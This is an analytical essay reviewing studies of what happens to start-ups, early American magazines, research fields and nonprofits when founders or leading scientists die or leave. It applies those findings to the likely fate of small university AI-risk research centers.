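Deaths give cleaner evidence than other departures because their timing is rarely related to how the organization is doing. Researchers can compare organizations after a founder's death with similar organizations whose founders lived, over the same years. Sudden deaths give even cleaner evidence, since a long illness gives colleagues time to prepare and may weaken the organization before the founder dies.

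A founder who dies cannot train a successor, introduce them to donors or answer questions later. Studies of deaths therefore probably exaggerate the harm from an orderly retirement such as Price's at Cambridge. They are a better guide to what happens when a founder leaves suddenly.

### When the founders of young companies die

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, began with 16,127 Norwegian companies, each with a majority owner and at least one employee in its first year. In 205 of these, the owner died before the end of 2010. They matched each of these 205 with a similar company founded in the same year and compared how the two groups changed. An owner's death reduced a company's survival by about 25 percent and doubled its risk of bankruptcy. Four or five years later, the affected companies showed no sign of recovery.

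The heirs' preferences cannot explain the bankruptcy figure. Heirs might close a company simply because they do not want to run it, but in Norway bankruptcy means that creditors take control. Becker and Hvide also found no sign that the affected companies had been weaker to begin with, either in their initial size or in their performance before the death.

Any abrupt change of leader can disrupt a company, so Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who were founders with the deaths of those who were not. The founders' deaths did much more damage. This suggests that the founders brought something hard to replace, although companies that had already hired an outside chief executive may have been sturdier in other ways too.

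*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), the published version, covers nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the larger sample came from 73,000 companies founded between 1999 and 2015, and anyone who owned at least 10% at the start counted as an entrepreneur. Small start-ups were more likely to fail after the death. Larger ones mostly survived but grew less, with sales about 60% lower on average. The effect was weaker when the founder had put up money but did not work at the company.

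The two versions differ on whether age and size protect a company. In the first, the harm was weaker in companies more than seven years old, and Becker and Hvide could not detect it in the largest fifth of companies, which had more than about eight employees. The later results show serious harm to larger start-ups, and Monash Business School reports a major setback even for those more than eight years old. The later results deserve more weight because they draw on about seven times as many deaths.

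Losing people other than founders can also do lasting damage. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, studied roughly 25,000 American start-ups in which a member of the original team died prematurely. They defined founders broadly, as the owners and the best-paid people present from the start, and called everyone else who joined in the first year an early joiner.

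A founder's death reduced a start-up's chance of survival almost at once, with no further decline over the next five years. An early joiner's death had a much smaller effect on survival, but it cut employment and revenue by about 6% for at least ten years. When someone who had joined in the second year died, the start-up recovered within two or three years. Choi and colleagues think the first employees hold much of a young organization's working knowledge. If they are right, a center could survive its founder's departure and still suffer badly from losing a long-serving administrator.

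A founder's death can also weaken an organization's finances. Medeiros (2021) used confidential records from Brazil's central bank and other institutions to study start-ups' loans after a founder died. The probability of default rose by 7 percentage points, and the deaths of founders who had also managed the business accounted for most of the increase. Founder dependence and financial weakness may therefore be partly the same problem, so it is harder to tell which one caused an organization to fail.

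### Magazines with a cause

The AI-risk centers began with people who were worried about a particular danger. Early American magazines are a closer match for them than most companies, which exist to make money, because many of the magazines promoted a religion or a social reform. Haveman and Khaire followed 2,593 magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 had failed by 1860. They recorded when each magazine's first editor or first publisher left, then estimated how the departure changed the failure rate, controlling for the magazine's age, location and other circumstances.

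The editor chose what a magazine published, while the publisher managed its finances and printing. Haveman and Khaire estimate that losing the founding editor raised a magazine's failure rate by about 74%. Their estimate for losing the founding publisher was about 42%, which could be due to chance. This is some evidence that losing the person who shapes the content is worse than losing the person who runs the business, but the gap between the two estimates is not large.

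Haveman and Khaire measured ideology by counting words of strong conviction in 120 prospectuses, the statements in which new magazines set out their aims. They classed religious and reform magazines as strongly ideological, and scientific, medical, farming, literary and general ones as weakly so. Strongly ideological magazines generally lasted longer, but losing their founding editor hurt them more. They suggest this is because a zealous founder is hard to replace with someone equally zealous. The loss was especially damaging to these magazines when the founder had been both editor and publisher.

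Magazines with ties to a church, a college or a learned society had a failure rate about 37% lower than otherwise similar magazines. A parent body can provide money and respectability, and its members may know someone with the right beliefs who could take over. It is less clear that these ties helped specifically after a founding editor left. They seem to have reduced the harm from the departure only at strongly ideological magazines, and even that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

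The study has serious limits. Haveman and Khaire had to leave out nearly 40% of the yearly records because those records did not name the editor. They also gave every magazine of a given type the same ideology score. One table labels the ideology scale in the opposite direction from the text, and if that label were correct, the main finding about ideology would reverse. The label is probably a mistake, since they consistently interpret the numbers the other way. More seriously, they did not separate deaths from resignations, and some editors surely left because they could see the magazine was failing.

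Earlier research had mixed results. Haveman and Khaire list Glenn Carroll's 1984 study of newspaper publishers among those that found a change of leader harmful. They also cite work in which new chief executives improved an organization's chances of survival, and several studies that found no difference in performance between founder-run companies and others. They think the effect depends on the founder, the job and the organization, which fits these results better than any general rule.

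How much a successor changes may matter as well. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They argue that replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider destabilizes a company, but changing the founder's approach to employing people destabilizes it more. An outsider who keeps that approach might therefore be less disruptive than an insider who changes it.

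### What happens to the founder's direction

The best evidence on start-ups suggests that they become less likely to change after losing a founder, though they might be expected to drift from their original purpose. In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim found this by using premature deaths to compare start-ups that lost a founder with others that did not. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the changes were moves to a new industry or location, and the risk of stagnation almost doubled in economic downturns.

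A likely reason is that a founder has the authority to propose drastic changes and have people accept them. The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the same industry, perhaps because these founders were more attached to what they knew. A research center can drift one appointment or grant at a time, and a study of changes in industry would miss most of these steps.

Former leaders who stay involved can also delay change. Quigley and Hambrick (2012) examined 181 changes of chief executive at high-technology companies. When the previous chief executive stayed on as chair of the board, the successor made fewer changes, and the company's performance changed less, for better or worse. Changes increased after the former chief executive left the board. If university centers behave the same way, a founder who retires into an advisory role may postpone drift for several years,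 and a short study would miss the drift.

### When leading scientists die

University scientists are more like the staff of an AI-risk center than magazine editors or shopkeepers are. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools who had coauthored papers with one of 112 eminent biomedical scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It compared them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died. The study excluded another 136 eminent scientists whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated.

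The coauthors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take time to use up a leading scientist's last ideas, and that they may not feel the loss until their next grant application, since a typical grant runs for three to five years.

Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether the coauthors had lost a powerful ally or a source of ideas. The decline was steeper for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, but not for those whose dead collaborator had close ties to the panels that award government grants. This makes the loss of ideas the more plausible explanation, though the researchers acknowledge that influence could have worked in ways they did not measure, such as speaking privately to a journal editor.

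*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of 452 leading scientists affected their research areas. A computer program grouped papers by subject, which made it possible to count papers by people who had never worked with the scientist. Compared with similar areas whose leading scientist had lived, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which could be chance. About 23% fewer government grants were connected to collaborators' papers, and 12% more to other people's.

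Many of the new papers came from scientists outside the area, who drew on different earlier research. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used their control of money or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own area. Fewer outsiders entered where the surviving collaborators were tight-knit or had influence over funding and publication.

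Only about two-fifths of these deaths were sudden, so this sample is less suited than the earlier one to isolating the effect of a death, but outsiders' contributions rose after both sudden and expected deaths. The more important limit is that the study covers biomedical scientists, who mostly work in small, fairly independent groups. Azoulay and colleagues explicitly warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure.

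The two studies imply that losing a leader can hurt the people nearby but help the field. A donor who cares about a field of research should not assume that a weaker center means a weaker field.

### Founder's syndrome

People who run or advise nonprofits call trouble with founders *founder's syndrome*. By Carleton University's definition, it "occurs when founders retain too much control over their organization". Nonprofit Quarterly's *Rediagnosing Founder’s Syndrome* (2013) lists four supposed symptoms: treating the organization as one's own, failing to delegate, leaving badly, and clinging to the original vision.

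The evidence for a distinct founder's syndrome is thin. In *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome*, Block and Rosenberg (2002) surveyed nonprofits in Colorado and compared founder-led groups with the rest. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, 31% of the founder-led groups had term limits for board members, against 49% of the others, and 80% held board meetings at least quarterly, against 87%. But the founder-led groups were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, to send out agendas in advance and to get full attendance at board meetings.

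Block and Rosenberg concluded that there was considerable truth in some of the stories about founders. Nonprofit Quarterly calls the results inconclusive, which seems the better reading. The founder-led groups had smaller budgets, and small nonprofits may have fewer formal rules whoever runs them. The survey also compared groups at a single point in time, so it cannot show what happened when a founder left. The magazine adds that leaders who are not founders can have the same faults, and cites Lawrence Small, who ran the Smithsonian imperiously from the day he took over.

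Larger studies suggest that keeping a founder in control of a company lowers its value. *The throne vs. the kingdom*, a later study by Wasserman, covers more than 6,000 private companies and counts two levels of founder control, staying on as chief executive and controlling the board. Each level was associated with a valuation 17 to 22% lower. Some of this association may reflect the reverse effect, since founders have less reason to give up control of a company that investors do not want.

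*Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, 2018) found that nonprofits often did best when a departing founder kept some role, contrary to the usual advice that founders should make a clean break. The study identified 106 organizations where a founder had stepped down, from a random sample of 2,000 American nonprofits, and a separate survey covered another 202 with the same experience. Nearly half of the founders kept some role afterward.

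This is encouraging for centers whose founders retire gradually, but it has the same weakness as other evidence from voluntary departures. A founder who leaves on good terms is more likely to be invited to stay involved, so goodwill may explain both the continuing role and the good result. The study also comes from a consultancy that advises nonprofits and so has a professional interest in carefully planned transitions.

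The most recent work, *Avoiding founder's syndrome through good governance* (Kislenko and Barr, 2025), draws on interviews with 34 founders and board members of founder-led organizations. It recommends a strong and engaged board as one of the best checks on a founder's control. The interviews are useful for learning how a difficult transition unfolds, but there are too few to show how common the difficulty is or whether a stronger board prevents it. The advice also needs adapting for a university, where a center's board can usually advise the director but only the university can dismiss them.

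### What to expect of a small university center

A small center is much like the young organizations in these studies, because its founder often chose the subject, hired the first researchers and persuaded the donors. Suddenly losing such a founder would probably do lasting harm, particularly if the founder also managed the center. A planned retirement would probably be much safer, especially if the founder remained available for advice.

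Any harm from losing a founder may be slow to appear, because a center that looks healthy a year later may still be spending money the founder raised. Existing grants and contracts could hide the harm for three or four years, about as long as the decline among the dead scientists' coauthors took to become clear.

The findings on magazines suggest that a center with a strong sense of mission would find its founder especially hard to replace. A host institution could help find a successor, as a church might have done for its magazine, but it may have different priorities from the center. A philosophy faculty, for example, can value good papers on human extinction without caring much whether the next director is worried about extinction.

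Companies are an imperfect comparison because a company's founder usually owns a large part of it, so a death passes shares to heirs and may alarm lenders. A center's founder owns none of it, and the university can keep paying the staff, which should make a center safer than a start-up. But a university can stop a center from using its grants, as Oxford did with FHI, whereas a company can normally spend the money it has in the bank. The Norwegian and American data on start-ups include nothing similar to Oxford's restriction.

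A company can also promote any capable employee and pay whatever the job requires, whereas GPI and CSER both struggled to find a long-term director. A center could therefore decline after its founder leaves because the job stays vacant or is filled only temporarily, even if many people would have been good at it.

In the studies of scientists, many of the coauthors ran their own laboratories, and only about 12% worked in the same place as the scientist who died. They lost a colleague but generally kept their jobs. Researchers on short contracts at a center could lose both, so their output would probably fall by more than the 5 to 8% found in those studies.

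These figures are also averages, and luck could still matter a great deal in any single case. About 12% of the magazines in Haveman and Khaire's sample failed in a typical year. A failure rate 74% higher would be about 21%, so roughly four in five magazines would still have survived the following year without their founding editor. If university centers faced similar odds, most would survive for at least a year or two after their founder left, and any one center's survival would be weak evidence of how dangerous the departure had been.
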